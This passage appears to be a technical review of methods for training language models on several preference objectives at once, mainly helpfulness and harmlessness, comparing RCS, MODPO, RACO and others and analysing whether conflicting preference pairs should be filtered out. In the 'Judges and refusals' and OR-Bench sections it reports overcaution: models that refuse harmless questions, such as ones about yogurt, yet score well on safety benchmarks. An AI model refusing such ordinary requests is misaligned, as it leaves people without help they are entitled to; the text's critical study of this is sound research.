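Xu and colleagues tested RCS in simultaneous training, where a model learns both objectives at once. They trained Llama-3 on 10,000 prompts each from PKU-SafeRLHF and UltraFeedback, scored the sampled responses with ArmoRM, and gave both objectives equal weight. The comparison included GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each response with others to the same prompt. GRPO used the weighted average of the rewards.

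| Method | Trains on newly sampled responses | Harmless rate (%) | Helpful win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | – | 46.73 | 50.00 |
| DPO on the original pairs | No | 56.15 | 71.05 |
| DPO soups | No | 60.38 | 67.32 |
| MOD | No | 67.30 | 68.32 |
| MODPO | No | 69.42 | 75.03 |
| GRPO | Yes | 90.19 | 74.03 |
| RSDPO-W | Yes | 94.03 | 70.06 |
| MO-ODPO | Yes | 95.00 | 69.06 |
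| RCS | Yes | 96.34 | 77.01 |

RCS dominates every other method in the table. Its average over the two measures is 23.07 points higher than that of DPO trained on the original pairs, the improvement the paper's abstract reports.

But RCS's lead over the other methods that sample new responses is much smaller than the gap between those methods and the rest. All four methods that sample new responses have harmless rates above 90%, and none of the others reaches 70%. The new responses come from the model in training or its fine-tuned starting point, so they resemble what the model would write. They are also scored on both objectives, while each original pair is labeled for only one. Either difference could explain most of the gain in harmlessness, even without any filtering of conflicts.

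#### These are points, not fronts

The table shows each method at only one setting, although several are designed to serve many weights. MO-ODPO, for example, can move to another weight when the user changes the prompt, while RCS needs a new dataset and another training run. Results at one setting don't show this advantage, or whether changing the weight actually changes the model's behavior. When Lee and colleagues trained MO-ODPO on Llama-2-7B by updating only small adapter matrices, its scores barely changed with the weight. Xu and colleagues also trained with adapters, so their MO-ODPO model may have had the same problem.

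MODPO's point may not be at equal weights. One appendix to the paper says that the comparison used equal weights, but another says that MODPO gave the current objective 90% of the weight. MODPO's two figures also match those of its earlier run on mixed data, which gave helpfulness 90% of the weight. If these are the same run, MODPO's low harmless rate is partly due to the heavy weight on helpfulness.

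The baselines also rank differently across papers. MODPO beats MOD on both measures here, but MOD had the better front in Li and colleagues' tests.

The nearest thing to a front for RCS is a run at three weights:

| Weight on harmlessness | Weight on helpfulness | Harmless rate (%) | Helpful win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 97.50 | 71.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 96.34 | 77.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 93.84 | 78.75 |

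Raising an objective's weight raises its score, and none of the three models dominates another. But the scores span a small range, less than 4 points for harmlessness and less than 8 for helpfulness. With the fine-tuned starting model as the reference point, the equal-weight model alone covers 93% of the hypervolume that all three cover together, so a developer would gain little by training the other two.

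### What the consistency rule adds

RSDPO-W allows the best test of the consistency rule, because Xu and colleagues describe the rule as the only difference between it and RCS in simultaneous training. They ran both methods in six settings:

| Setting | RSDPO-W: harmless (%) | RCS: harmless (%) | RSDPO-W: helpful (%) | RCS: helpful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, two objectives | 94.03 | 96.34 | 70.06 | 77.01 |
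| Llama-3, three objectives | 87.88 | 92.30 | 71.05 | 74.90 |
| Llama-3, four objectives | 96.15 | 99.23 | 60.12 | 64.84 |
| Llama-3, PKU-SafeRLHF prompts only | 94.50 | 98.07 | 57.80 | 62.36 |
| Mistral-7B | 95.00 | 95.76 | 65.34 | 78.88 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70.76 | 80.76 | 58.13 | 61.98 |

The third objective is truthfulness and the fourth is conciseness. RCS did better on both measures in all six settings. Some of the differences are small enough to be chance, such as the harmlessness gain in the top row, which is 12 of 520 prompts. But chance is unlikely to explain why all 12 comparisons favor RCS, even though the settings share test prompts and judges and so aren't fully independent.

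This is the strongest evidence in favour of removing conflicts from sampled data, although most of the gain in harmlessness came from switching to RSDPO-W. In the two-objective Llama-3 setting, moving from the original pairs to RSDPO-W raised the harmless rate by 38 points and lowered the helpful win rate by 1. Adding the rule then raised the harmless rate by 2 points and the helpful win rate by 7.

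In sequential training on HelpSteer2, the same rule had the opposite effect on helpfulness, lowering it by 7 points. This is probably because the two methods pick pairs differently. Sequential training picks the pair with the widest helpfulness gap, so the rule mostly blocks pairs that would damage harmlessness. Simultaneous training picks the pair with the widest average gap, so a large gain in harmlessness can outweigh a loss of helpfulness. Suppose the chosen response in one pair scores 0.8 higher than the rejected one on harmlessness but 0.2 lower on helpfulness, for an average gap of 0.3. In another pair, it scores 0.3 higher on harmlessness and 0.2 higher on helpfulness, for an average of 0.25. RSDPO-W would pick the first pair, which teaches the model to be less helpful, but the consistency rule removes it.

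The rule probably changes only a minority of the pairs. If scores on two objectives are normally distributed with equal spread, the responses with the highest and lowest averages out of ten already form a consistent pair about 95% of the time when the objectives are independent, and about two thirds of the time when their correlation is −0.65. A 7-point gain in helpfulness is surprisingly large for such a small change in the data, and repeated training runs would help show how much of it is stable.

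Adding objectives still lowers the helpful win rate of the Llama-3 RCS model, from 77.01% with two objectives to 74.90% with three and 64.84% with four. With four, its helpful win rate is practically level with that of DPO on the original pairs (64.34%), although RCS is far ahead on harmlessness and truthfulness.

### Judges and refusals

A method can look better than it is if the same reward model selects the training data and grades the results. Lee and colleagues tested for this by regrading their existing answers with reward models not used in training. Their own method kept its lead, but the front of Rewards-in-Context, which trains a model to match requested scores, fell far behind those of the reinforcement learning methods. Rewards-in-Context had evidently learned to produce answers that scored well on one set of reward models but not on others.

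Neither SIPO nor RCS reuses a scorer so directly in its main comparison. SIPO selects responses by implicit reward and grades the results with separate reward models. However, the BeaverTails graders come from the group that published the dataset, so they may reflect its annotators' preferences. RCS selects responses with ArmoRM and grades the results with Llama-Guard and GPT-4o.

GPT-4o could still share a bias with ArmoRM, such as a preference for long answers. But length can't explain RCS's lead in the four-objective experiment. RCS had the highest helpful win rate there, and its answers were the shortest on average, with a length of 1,234 compared with 1,268 for RSDPO-W and 1,371 for DPO on the original pairs.

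Refusals are a bigger problem, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect harmless rate on AdvBench. That model would score badly on AlpacaEval, but AlpacaEval uses different prompts. A model that refuses whatever sounds dangerous and answers everything else can therefore score well on both, even if it refuses to tell someone how to kill a frozen computer program.

The separate prompts also mean that there is little trade-off between the two scores. A model that reliably distinguishes harmful requests from ordinary ones could score close to 100% on both, which may be one reason RCS's results change so little with the weight. Li and colleagues, by contrast, grade both objectives on the same questions, so a refusal raises the harmlessness score but lowers the helpfulness score, and their fronts measure that trade-off.

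The methods differ more on WildJailbreak, a harder safety test with prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. RCS had a harmless rate of 66.50%, compared with 59.85% for MO-ODPO and 53.50% for RSDPO-W. Its lead over RSDPO-W was 13 points, compared with 2 on AdvBench. This supports the consistency rule, but a model that refused every prompt would also score well on this test.

Reward models can make the problem worse by rewarding refusals. Lee and colleagues found that models trained on Anthropic-HH with a high weight on harmlessness refused to answer questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, while a different one penalised them. If only the training reward model were used to plot the Pareto front, needless refusals would appear as progress.

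### The adapted RCS baseline with 15 objectives

Tong and colleagues include a baseline called "RCS-adapted" in their tests of STAGE. They trained two models on 15 objectives and averaged the results over 16 benchmark scores:

| Method | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.78 | 52.38 |
| Adapted Curri-DPO | 36.38 | 56.58 |
| Adapted RCS | 38.58 | 57.01 |
| Reinforcement learning on the average of 15 scores | 39.18 | 56.71 |
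| Reinforcement learning on one overall score | 39.32 | 57.59 |
| STAGE | 44.81 | 62.93 |

The adapted RCS baseline improved both models by about five points. It did about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning and clearly worse than STAGE.

This baseline doesn't test a dominance filter because it trains on the replacement pairs, in which Qwen3-235B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. The larger model's answers are probably better on most objectives, but a pair stays in the data even if the larger model's answer is worse on some of them. For example, a longer and more accurate answer could be less candid about what the model doesn't know.

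Training on such pairs mainly teaches a model to imitate a much stronger one. Qwen3-0.6B's rejected responses are its own, which is close to the case where DPO makes a model write like the chosen responses. Any benefit from imitation would appear whether or not conflicts between objectives matter.

The comparison with Curri-DPO, which trains on easy pairs before hard ones, shows that little of the original method remains. The first stage of the adapted Curri-DPO uses the same pairing of Qwen3-235B with Qwen3-0.6B, and its later stages take the rejected responses from models with 8 and 30 billion parameters. The 2.2-point difference between the two baselines on Qwen3-0.6B therefore reflects the choice of weaker model and the training schedule, not how the baselines treat conflicts.

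With Qwen3-0.6B, about 90% of STAGE's lead over the adapted RCS baseline in average score comes from two of the 16 scores, both of which measure refusal. They come from OR-Bench, which checks whether a model rejects toxic prompts and whether it answers safe prompts that sound dangerous. STAGE scored 88.95 and 63.92 on these, while adapted RCS scored 48.36 and 15.11.

### When a short front is to be expected

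A short front can mean either that the model doesn't respond to the weights or that there is little trade-off between the objectives. Lee and colleagues give examples of both long and short fronts. Their method, MAESTRO, trains one model by reinforcement learning and states the weights in the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." It keeps shifting training towards the weights on which the model currently performs worst.

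To measure conflict separately from any method, they took answers from a model that had trained on none of the objectives. They then counted how often two reward models put a pair of answers in the same order:

| Dataset | Objectives | Same order (%) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 26.1 | −0.66 |
| BeaverTails | Humour, helpfulness | 35.6 | −0.43 |
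| Reddit summaries | Summary quality, faithfulness | 43.6 | −0.19 |
| Reddit summaries | Quality by another reward model, faithfulness | 43.8 | −0.19 |

On BeaverTails, where the objectives conflict strongly, MAESTRO produced a long front for harmlessness and helpfulness. Its hypervolume, averaged over five training runs, was 10.59, compared with 9.48 for the best competing method. For the first pair of summary objectives, the two methods scored about the same, at 1.48 and 1.47. With the other reward model for quality, MAESTRO's front was a single point, and its answers were nearly identical at every weight.

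The short front comes mostly from the objectives, not from a failure by MAESTRO to learn the weights. Lee and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning separately for each weight, so the weights had to affect training, and even those models differed only slightly.

Weak conflict can't be the whole explanation, though. An agreement rate near 50% means that the objectives are almost independent, not that they want the same thing. Take the exact solution of the penalised reward problem and assume that both rewards follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of ρ. Moving all the weight from one objective to the other then changes the average score on each by

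$$\frac{1-\rho}{\beta}$$

At the correlations in the table, this gives 1.66/β for harmlessness and helpfulness and 1.19/β for the summary objectives. The front for summaries should therefore be about 28% shorter, but it should not shrink to a single point. Perhaps a good short summary can come close to the maximum on both quality and faithfulness, so that changing the weight doesn't change what the model writes.

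The formula is zero only when ρ = 1, where the two objectives rank every pair of responses the same way. A dominance filter creates this kind of agreement in the training data, however often the objectives disagreed before filtering.

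## Does removing conflicts erase the information about trade-offs?

Take a pair on which helpfulness and harmlessness both prefer the first response, and let *m* again be the DPO margin of the first response over the second. The weighted DPO loss on that pair is

$$L = -w\log\sigma(m)-(1-w)\log\sigma(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$$

The weight *w* cancels out. The same happens with any number of objectives, because their weights sum to one. If a dominance filter leaves only pairs like this, training at *w* = 0.1 and at *w* = 0.9 with the same random seed produces the same model.

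A conflicting pair, by contrast, acts as a soft label whose target margin, log(*w*/(1 − *w*)), depends on the weight. If a share *c* of the pairs conflict, and *m* on those pairs compares the more helpful response with the more harmless one, the weight affects the gradient by

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\nabla L_w = -c\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{conflicting}}[\nabla m]$$

For a given average ∇*m*, halving the share of conflicting pairs halves the effect of the weight *w*, and removing them all removes the effect. Adding more agreeing pairs doesn't help, because a million of them contain no more information about *w* than ten do.

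DPO soups and MOD have the same problem. If the helpfulness and harmlessness labels match on every pair, the two single-objective models are identical, and combining a model with itself gives the same model at every weight.

### Where the weight can come back

The cancellation requires all objectives to label the same pairs. If the helpfulness and harmlessness pairs come from different prompts, the weight still determines how much each set of prompts counts, even if no pair has a conflict. That is why the two filtered models in the VC-Soup experiments differed, and why averaging them at different weights still produced a Pareto front, though a shorter one.

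The size of the score gaps can also bring the weight back. Recall the sibling answers A, with helpfulness and harmlessness scores of (0.6, 0.9), and C, with (0.4, 1.0), and the poor answer F, with (0.2, 0.6). A filter drops the pair of A and C but keeps A over F and C over F. The labels on those two pairs don't show whether A or C is better. The weighted gaps do:

- A over F: 0.4*w* + 0.3(1 − *w*) = 0.3 + 0.1*w*
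- C over F: 0.2*w* + 0.4(1 − *w*) = 0.4 − 0.2*w*

Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.3*w* − 0.1, which is A's weighted lead over C. It changes sign at *w* = 1/3, as in the direct comparison. So the filter removes the trade-off from the labels, but it remains in the scores for training methods that use them.

MODPO uses them in its margin term. But when each pair has one fixed label, the margins keep growing past these targets, and the weight changes only how strongly each pair influences training. The MODPO variant with random labels, which puts the whole weighted gap into the margin, could recover the order of A and C from the two surviving pairs.

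RCS still uses the weight *w* to choose the preference pair. Each dataset is free of conflict and its DPO loss contains no *w*, but with a different weight RCS can select the pair C over F instead of A over F, which changes the dataset. The effect was modest when Xu and colleagues tested three weights.

SIPO gets its steerability from its first stage, in which the two single-objective models still train on the conflicting labels. In the second stage, both models train on the same pairs, which rank a new response above the two originals. Any remaining difference between the models therefore comes from the conflicting labels SIPO was designed to overcome.

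### Varying the share of conflicts

Li and colleagues tested the effect of conflicts directly by comparing the fronts produced by equal-sized training sets in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs conflicted. They tested DPO soups and MODPO with Alpaca-7B, using harmlessness and helpfulness from BeaverTails and correctness and verbosity from HelpSteer. They repeated the BeaverTails test for soups with Llama-2-7B.

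Raising the share of conflicting pairs lowered the Pareto front on both datasets and with both methods. With DPO soups and 90% conflicting pairs, the front fell close to the scores of the model before preference training. Average scores fell on every objective, more for helpfulness and harmlessness than for correctness and verbosity. But sets with fewer conflicts generally produced narrower fronts.

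A rough calculation reproduces both effects. Suppose each objective rates its preferred response one unit higher than the other, and a model gains the average gap between the chosen and rejected responses it trains on. A model trained on helpfulness labels then gains 1 on helpfulness, whatever the share of conflicts. On harmlessness, it gains 1 from each agreeing pair and loses 1 from each conflicting pair, for an average of 1 − 2*c*. The harmlessness model is the mirror image. If averaging the models' parameters averages their scores, the soups gain the following amounts of helpfulness and harmlessness:

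| Share of conflicts | All weight on helpfulness | Equal weights | All weight on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 30% | (1, 0.4) | (0.7, 0.7) | (0.4, 1) |
| 60% | (1, −0.2) | (0.4, 0.4) | (−0.2, 1) |
| 90% | (1, −0.8) | (0.1, 0.1) | (−0.8, 1) |

At 90%, the balanced model has barely moved from its starting point of (0, 0), which resembles what Li and colleagues saw. At 0%, the front is a single point.

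The paper conjectures that the narrowing occurs because limiting conflicts may make the data less versatile, which keeps single objectives from reaching higher scores at some weights. The cancellation of *w* is a more basic reason. A developer could fix a lack of variety by collecting more varied agreeing pairs, but two models trained on identical labels would still not differ, however varied the pairs were.

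The conjecture may still explain whether a wide front is worth having. In the table, all the extra width comes from losses, so there is no reason to choose another model over the one trained without conflicts. Wider gaps on conflicting pairs would change that. If 60% of pairs conflicted and had gaps of 1.5 units, the helpfulness model would gain 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 1.3 on helpfulness, more than it could gain from agreeing pairs alone. Wider gaps are plausible for helpfulness and harmlessness, since the most helpful answer to a dangerous question is often the most harmful one.

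#### A filter doesn't replace what it removes

Because the sets were equal in size, each added conflicting pair replaced an agreeing one. In a set of 1,000 pairs, going from 0% to 90% conflicts cuts the agreeing pairs from 1,000 to 100. The lower front could therefore come from having fewer agreeing pairs, more conflicting pairs, or both.

A developer with an existing dataset must instead choose whether to discard the conflicting pairs or keep them. Suppose the dataset has 400 agreeing and 600 conflicting pairs, and we add up the gains instead of averaging them, assuming that more pairs mean more training. Filtering gives (400, 400) at every weight. Keeping everything also gives (400, 400) at equal weights, because the conflicting pairs cancel out, but someone who wants only helpfulness can now get (1,000, −200). Under these assumptions, keeping the conflicting pairs gives users with unequal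 weights more options, and its only drawback for users with equal weights is longer training.

The calculation treats training as more additive than it is, and conflicts might do harm that it leaves out. But the experiment shows only that an agreeing pair is worth more than a conflicting one, which doesn't establish that removing the conflicting pairs improves a dataset.

### Putting mild conflicts back

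Xu and colleagues did try adding conflicts to a dataset without them. They took the RCS pairs for the helpfulness step and mixed in original pairs whose chosen response had the lower harmlessness reward, by less than 1:

| Share of inconsistent pairs | Harmless rate (%) | Helpful win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.42 | 71.13 |
| 5% | 83.07 | 71.67 |
| 10% | 82.11 | 73.04 |
| 20% | 75.00 | 74.28 |

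None of the four models dominates another. A developer can crudely adjust the trade-off by changing the share of inconsistent pairs, but each point of helpfulness gained comes with a larger loss of harmlessness as the share rises. The loss is 1.2 points of harmlessness per point of helpfulness between 0% and 10%, and 5.7 points between 10% and 20%. The changes up to 10% are small enough to be chance, since the drop in harmlessness is 12 of 520 answers. The drop from 10% to 20% is another 37 answers and is probably real.

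Xu and colleagues suggest that a small share of these pairs may help the model learn the trade-off between the objectives. But all the added pairs have helpfulness labels, so they train the model only towards the more helpful response. This moves the model along the trade-off but gives it no information about what someone with other priorities would want.

It is also unclear how many of the added pairs contain a real conflict. If the rewards follow the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of −1 means a 27% chance that an annotator would judge the chosen response more harmless, and a gap near zero means a chance of almost 50%. The mild conflicts are therefore the most likely to be scoring errors. Xu and colleagues instead propose choosing the exceptions by prompt, keeping inconsistent pairs for prompts where the objectives plainly compete.

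### What agreement alone can teach

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, argue that the Pareto front cannot be learned from only the pairs on which all objectives agree, because these leave out every comparison with a meaningful trade-off. Their method, MOPO (not to be confused with MODPO), keeps all the labels. It maximises a primary objective and requires each of the others to stay above a threshold, so users set thresholds instead of weights.

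They illustrate the argument with a toy problem in which the prompt *x* and the response *y* are numbers between 0 and 1. In reward set A, the objectives are *r*₁ = *e^x* + √*y* − *y* and *r*₂ = −sin *x* − *y*². In set B, they are *r*₁ = (*x* + *y*)² and *r*₂ = log((1 + *x*)/(1 + *y*)). For random pairs of responses, they drew one noisy label per objective from the Bradley-Terry model. They then trained policies with DPO on four datasets: the labels for *r*₁, the labels for *r*₂, only the pairs whose two labels matched, and labels drawn from one weighted sum of the rewards.

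All four policies missed large parts of the Pareto front. Maximising *r*₁ subject to a minimum for *r*₂ came close to the front, as did MOPO.

Set B is an extreme case. A larger *y* always raises *r*₁ and lowers *r*₂, so the true rewards conflict on every pair. Whenever the two labels match, one of them is a mistake. It may seem that a policy could learn nothing from such data, but the noise turns out to carry information. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the first response's lead on each reward. If the labels are independent, the chance that both favour the first response, given that they match, is

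$$\frac{\sigma(\Delta_1)\sigma(\Delta_2)}{\sigma(\Delta_1)\sigma(\Delta_2)+\sigma(-\Delta_1)\sigma(-\Delta_2)}=\sigma(\Delta_1+\Delta_2)$$

If the first response's leads on the two rewards are +2 and −1, for instance, the corresponding labels favour it 88% and 27% of the time. When the labels match, they favour it 73% of the time, the same rate as for a single reward with a lead of +1. Keeping only matching labels is therefore equivalent to labelling the remaining pairs by the sum of the two rewards. The filter fixes the trade-off at equal weights rather than erasing it, even though no one chose those weights.

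In set A, the front runs from *y* = 0, where *r*₂ is highest, to *y* = 0.25, where *r*₁ is highest. The sum peaks at a compromise, about 0.15. In set B, the sum is always highest at *y* = 1, which is also the best response for *r*₁ alone. So training on matching labels can push a policy toward a point on the front, but only one, and users can't change which.

This result depends on labels varying randomly and independently, as human labels might. It doesn't apply to a filter based on reward-model scores, which are the same for a given pair every time.

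#### Results with language models

Agnihotri and colleagues also included DPO on agreeing pairs as a baseline in their language-model tests. They trained five models on Anthropic-HH and scored the answers with reward models, on a normalised scale:

| Model | DPO on agreeing pairs: helpful, harmless | MODPO: helpful, harmless | MOPO: helpful, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | 0.22, 0.19 | 0.21, 0.20 | 0.29, 0.26 |
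| OpenChat-v3.5 | 0.28, 0.26 | 0.35, 0.33 | 0.43, 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.31, 0.30 | 0.32, 0.33 | 0.48, 0.46 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.32, 0.30 | 0.41, 0.39 | 0.45, 0.47 |
| Zephyr-7B | 0.34, 0.38 | 0.35, 0.33 | 0.53, 0.51 |

With every model, MOPO did better on both objectives than training on only the agreeing pairs. The conflicting pairs may not explain this gain, because MOPO also uses a different algorithm and more data. MODPO also trains on conflicting pairs, but it clearly outperformed the agreeing-pairs method with only two of the five models.

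In a test with three objectives, training on agreeing pairs scored higher than MODPO on helpfulness (0.18 against 0.04), humour (0.09 against −0.09) and harmlessness (0.11 against 0.08). Reinforcement learning on helpfulness alone reached 0.76 on that objective but scored −0.42 on humour and −0.23 on harmlessness. Agreeing pairs improved every objective modestly, roughly as one would expect from data that contains no trade-offs.

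### An experiment that excluded conflicts

Vu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for keeping conflicts. Their method, OGC-DPO, selects which labels to buy. It treats each combination of a response pair and an objective as a separate question, so a developer can ask which of two answers is safer without also asking which is more helpful.

In each of six rounds, the current model writes three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gives 3,000 pairs. OGC-DPO then requests 300 labels. It chooses the first 300 at random, and from the second round on it scores every possible question by multiplying two numbers. The first is the gap between the model's preference and a small estimator's prediction of the preference under the objective. The second is how much the resulting gradient differs from those of earlier questions about that objective. The score is therefore zero when the model's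 preference already matches the prediction, even if the gradient is very different from earlier ones.

This rule selects many conflicting pairs even though it doesn't explicitly test for conflict, because a model's ranking of such a pair can't match both objectives. Conflicts made up 50–60% of the selected pairs on PKU-SafeRLHF, 29–44% on UltraFeedback and 58–80% on HelpSteer.

Vu and colleagues then ran a version that skipped conflicting pairs and labeled the same number of pairs from the rest. Average reward fell in all nine combinations of three models with the three datasets. The largest drops were on PKU-SafeRLHF, with Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.2-3B. A smaller dataset can't explain these losses, because the number of labels stayed the same, though it might explain the loss in Xu and colleagues' filtering experiment.

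#### Informative and uninformative conflicts

Some conflicts contain more information than others. Vu and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a phishing website that collects personal data. One response declines but offers to explain how to collect data legitimately, and another declines and warns that phishing is a crime. The first scores 16.87 points higher on helpfulness and 6.19 lower on harmlessness, so anyone who gives helpfulness more than about 27% of the weight should prefer it. A dominance filter discards the pair, which removes an example of how to refuse usefully from the training data.

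In another pair, both responses refuse to give out a home address and end with the same sentence. One scores 0.25 points higher on helpfulness, and the other scores 2.69 points higher on harmlessness. A filter discards this pair too, probably without losing anything.

The examples suggest keeping conflicts with large gaps and dropping those with small ones. The add-back experiment instead admitted only pairs with a small harmlessness gap, which may be one reason it gained so little.

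#### How far the result reaches

Every run used a trainer that combines the objectives' gradients in a way designed to handle conflicts, so excluding conflicting pairs might have a different effect with a plain weighted loss. All runs also weighted the objectives equally, so the experiment tested whether conflicting pairs raise the average score, but not whether they let users choose different trade-offs along the Pareto front.

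Reward models stood in for annotators, and the same reward models graded the results. On two of the datasets, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, their labels were also close to random. The simulated annotator prefers the first response with probability σ(*R*₁ − *R*₂), where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the raw scores, which run roughly from 0 to 1 on these datasets. When asked whether a banana or a cabbage is clothing, one model replied that neither is, which scored 0.88 for truthfulness, and another replied "Banana is clothing", which scored 0.21. With a gap of 0.67, the annotator would label the second answer more truthful about a third of the time. Most gaps are much smaller, so for most pairs the probability is close to one half.

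That may be why the differences on these two datasets were small. On PKU-SafeRLHF, gaps of several points are common and the labels nearly always follow the scores, so the three settings there deserve the most weight.

### Reconciling the gradients

The trainer in those experiments comes from RACO (Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives), by Chen and colleagues. It keeps all the conflicting pairs and changes how each update combines them:

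1. Compute a DPO gradient *g_i* for each objective on a batch of pairs.
2. Average the gradients with the user's weights *w_i* to get *g*₀.
3. Find the mixture of gradients, with shares *p_i*, that points towards the objective making the least progress.
4. Cap each share at the user's weight, so that *p_i* becomes min(*p_i*, *w_i*).
5. Add a step in the direction of the capped mixture to *g*₀. Its length is a fraction *c* of the length of *g*₀ (here *c* is a setting between 0 and 1, not the share of conflicts).

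Suppose the gradients are *g*₁ = (1, 0) and *g*₂ = (−0.5, 1), the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and *c* = 0.4. The weighted gradient is (0.7, 0.2). A small step against it lowers the first loss at a rate of 0.70 but raises the second at 0.15. The third step puts the whole mixture on *g*₂, and the corrected gradient is about (0.57, 0.46). Both losses now fall, the first at a rate of 0.57 and the second at 0.18.

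The cap matters when the mixture includes both gradients. If the third step produces shares of 0.4 and 0.6, the cap lowers the second to 0.2, so the correction gives more weight to the objective the user cares about more. In tests, the cap helped most when the weights were most unequal.

Chen and colleagues prove that, with a small enough learning rate, any point RACO converges to is a critical point of the ordinary weighted loss. If RACO trained a fully flexible model to convergence, the soft label would therefore still determine the margins, and they would be the same as weighted DPO's. RACO's advantage has to come from the path the parameters take during training, or from where training stops.

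#### Results on summaries and safety

The main test used 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries and two objectives, quality and conciseness. The objectives conflicted on 60% of the pairs. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B with five different weightings of the objectives, and compared RACO with the weighted DPO loss and with AMoPO, another method without reward models. When the weights were unequal, the other two methods generally improved the favoured objective at the other's expense, while RACO improved both. RACO also had the outermost Pareto front with both models.

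The way they measured these fronts gives a clue to where the gain comes from. For each objective, they averaged σ(log π(*y*⁺) − log π(*y*⁻)) over 2,000 held-out pairs, where *y*⁺ is the response that objective prefers. On a conflicting pair, the two objectives prefer opposite responses, so their two values always add up to 1, whatever the model has learned. If 60% of the held-out pairs conflict and the rest agree, the two averages satisfy

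$$\text{quality}+\text{conciseness}=0.6+0.8\,a$$

where *a* is the average value on the agreeing pairs. A model can raise the total only by doing better on pairs where the objectives agree. The difference between the two averages depends only on the conflicting pairs. On this measure, then, agreeing pairs determine how far out the front lies and conflicting pairs determine where on it the model sits.

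In effect, RACO's correction shifts training towards agreement, as a filter does, but leaves enough of the conflict for the objective weights to have an effect. At the start of training, an agreeing pair contributes the same gradient to both objectives, and a conflicting pair contributes opposite gradients. Adding some of the neglected objective's gradient therefore strengthens the contribution of agreeing pairs and weakens that of conflicting pairs.

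Other tests scored newly written responses. RACO had the better Pareto front for quality against faithfulness in summaries, and for helpfulness against harmlessness on BeaverTails. GPT-5.1 also compared the BeaverTails answers, with instructions to put harmlessness first. At a helpfulness weight of 0.8, RACO won 53–77% of the comparisons against each baseline. At lower weights, it won less than 50% against some baselines, because those methods had become safer by giving up much of their helpfulness.

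Chen and colleagues didn't include a dominance filter among their baselines. Their results show that a developer can keep a dataset full of conflicts and still improve both objectives, but they don't show that filtering the same dataset would have done worse.

### The case for filtering anyway

Many apparent conflicts may be errors. Suppose two objectives really conflict on 5% of pairs and each label has an independent 8% chance of being wrong. The measured conflict rate is then about 18%, and more than three quarters of the apparent conflicts are mistakes, so dropping all of them would lose little information about trade-offs. The argument is weaker for BeaverTails, where label errors probably hide real conflicts more often than they create false ones.

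Steerability also has no value to a developer who releases one model with one set of priorities. They could still use conflicting pairs by picking the response with the higher weighted score, as RSDPO-W does. But Xu and colleagues found that RCS, which excludes those pairs, beat RSDPO-W in all 12 of their comparisons in simultaneous training. This is strong evidence against the claim that removing conflicts must hurt, at least when a developer can sample new responses to replace the excluded pairs.

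However, even a model without an adjustable trade-off needs some balance between helpfulness and harmlessness on questions where they conflict. If the data contains no such comparisons, nobody has decided whether the model should prefer answer A or answer C. Its behaviour will depend on the reference model, on what it learns from other prompts and, if the labels are noisy, on an accidental equal weighting of the two objectives.

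### How the trainer and the goal change the answer

The experiments seem to disagree about whether conflicting pairs help or harm, but a conflicting pair does different things under different training methods:

| Training method | Effect of a conflicting pair | Effect of removing all conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on one objective's labels | Improves that objective at the other's expense | Protects the other objective, but may slow progress on the first |
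| Weighted DPO loss | Sets a target margin that depends on the weight | The model is the same at every weight |
| DPO soups and MOD | Pushes the single-objective models apart | The single-objective models are identical |
| MODPO | Pulls less strongly as the conflict gets worse | The weight still acts through the size of the gaps |
| RACO | Gives the objectives different gradients to reconcile | The correction only makes each step longer |

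In the sequential experiments by Xu and colleagues, a model that had already learned harmlessness then trained on helpfulness labels alone. Every conflicting pair made the model less harmless, and there were no harmlessness labels to counteract this, so filtering out those pairs was bound to protect harmlessness. OGC-DPO can collect labels for both objectives in the same round, and its trainer looks for updates that improve both. A conflicting pair is then more likely to correct a mistake on one objective than to undo progress on the other.

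The source of the responses may matter as well. Vu and colleagues labelled pairs that the current model had just generated, so each label compared responses the model itself produces. Li and colleagues used the fixed responses in BeaverTails and HelpSteer, many of which their models might never generate.

Whether to remove conflicts also depends on the developer's goal. A developer who wants to add one skill without losing another can reasonably filter, and can use RCS to recover much of the lost helpfulness. One who wants the best average across objectives has some reason to keep conflicts with large score gaps, if the trainer can handle them. A developer who promises users a choice of weights needs either conflicting labels or the sizes of the score gaps, because without either, changing the weights has no effect.
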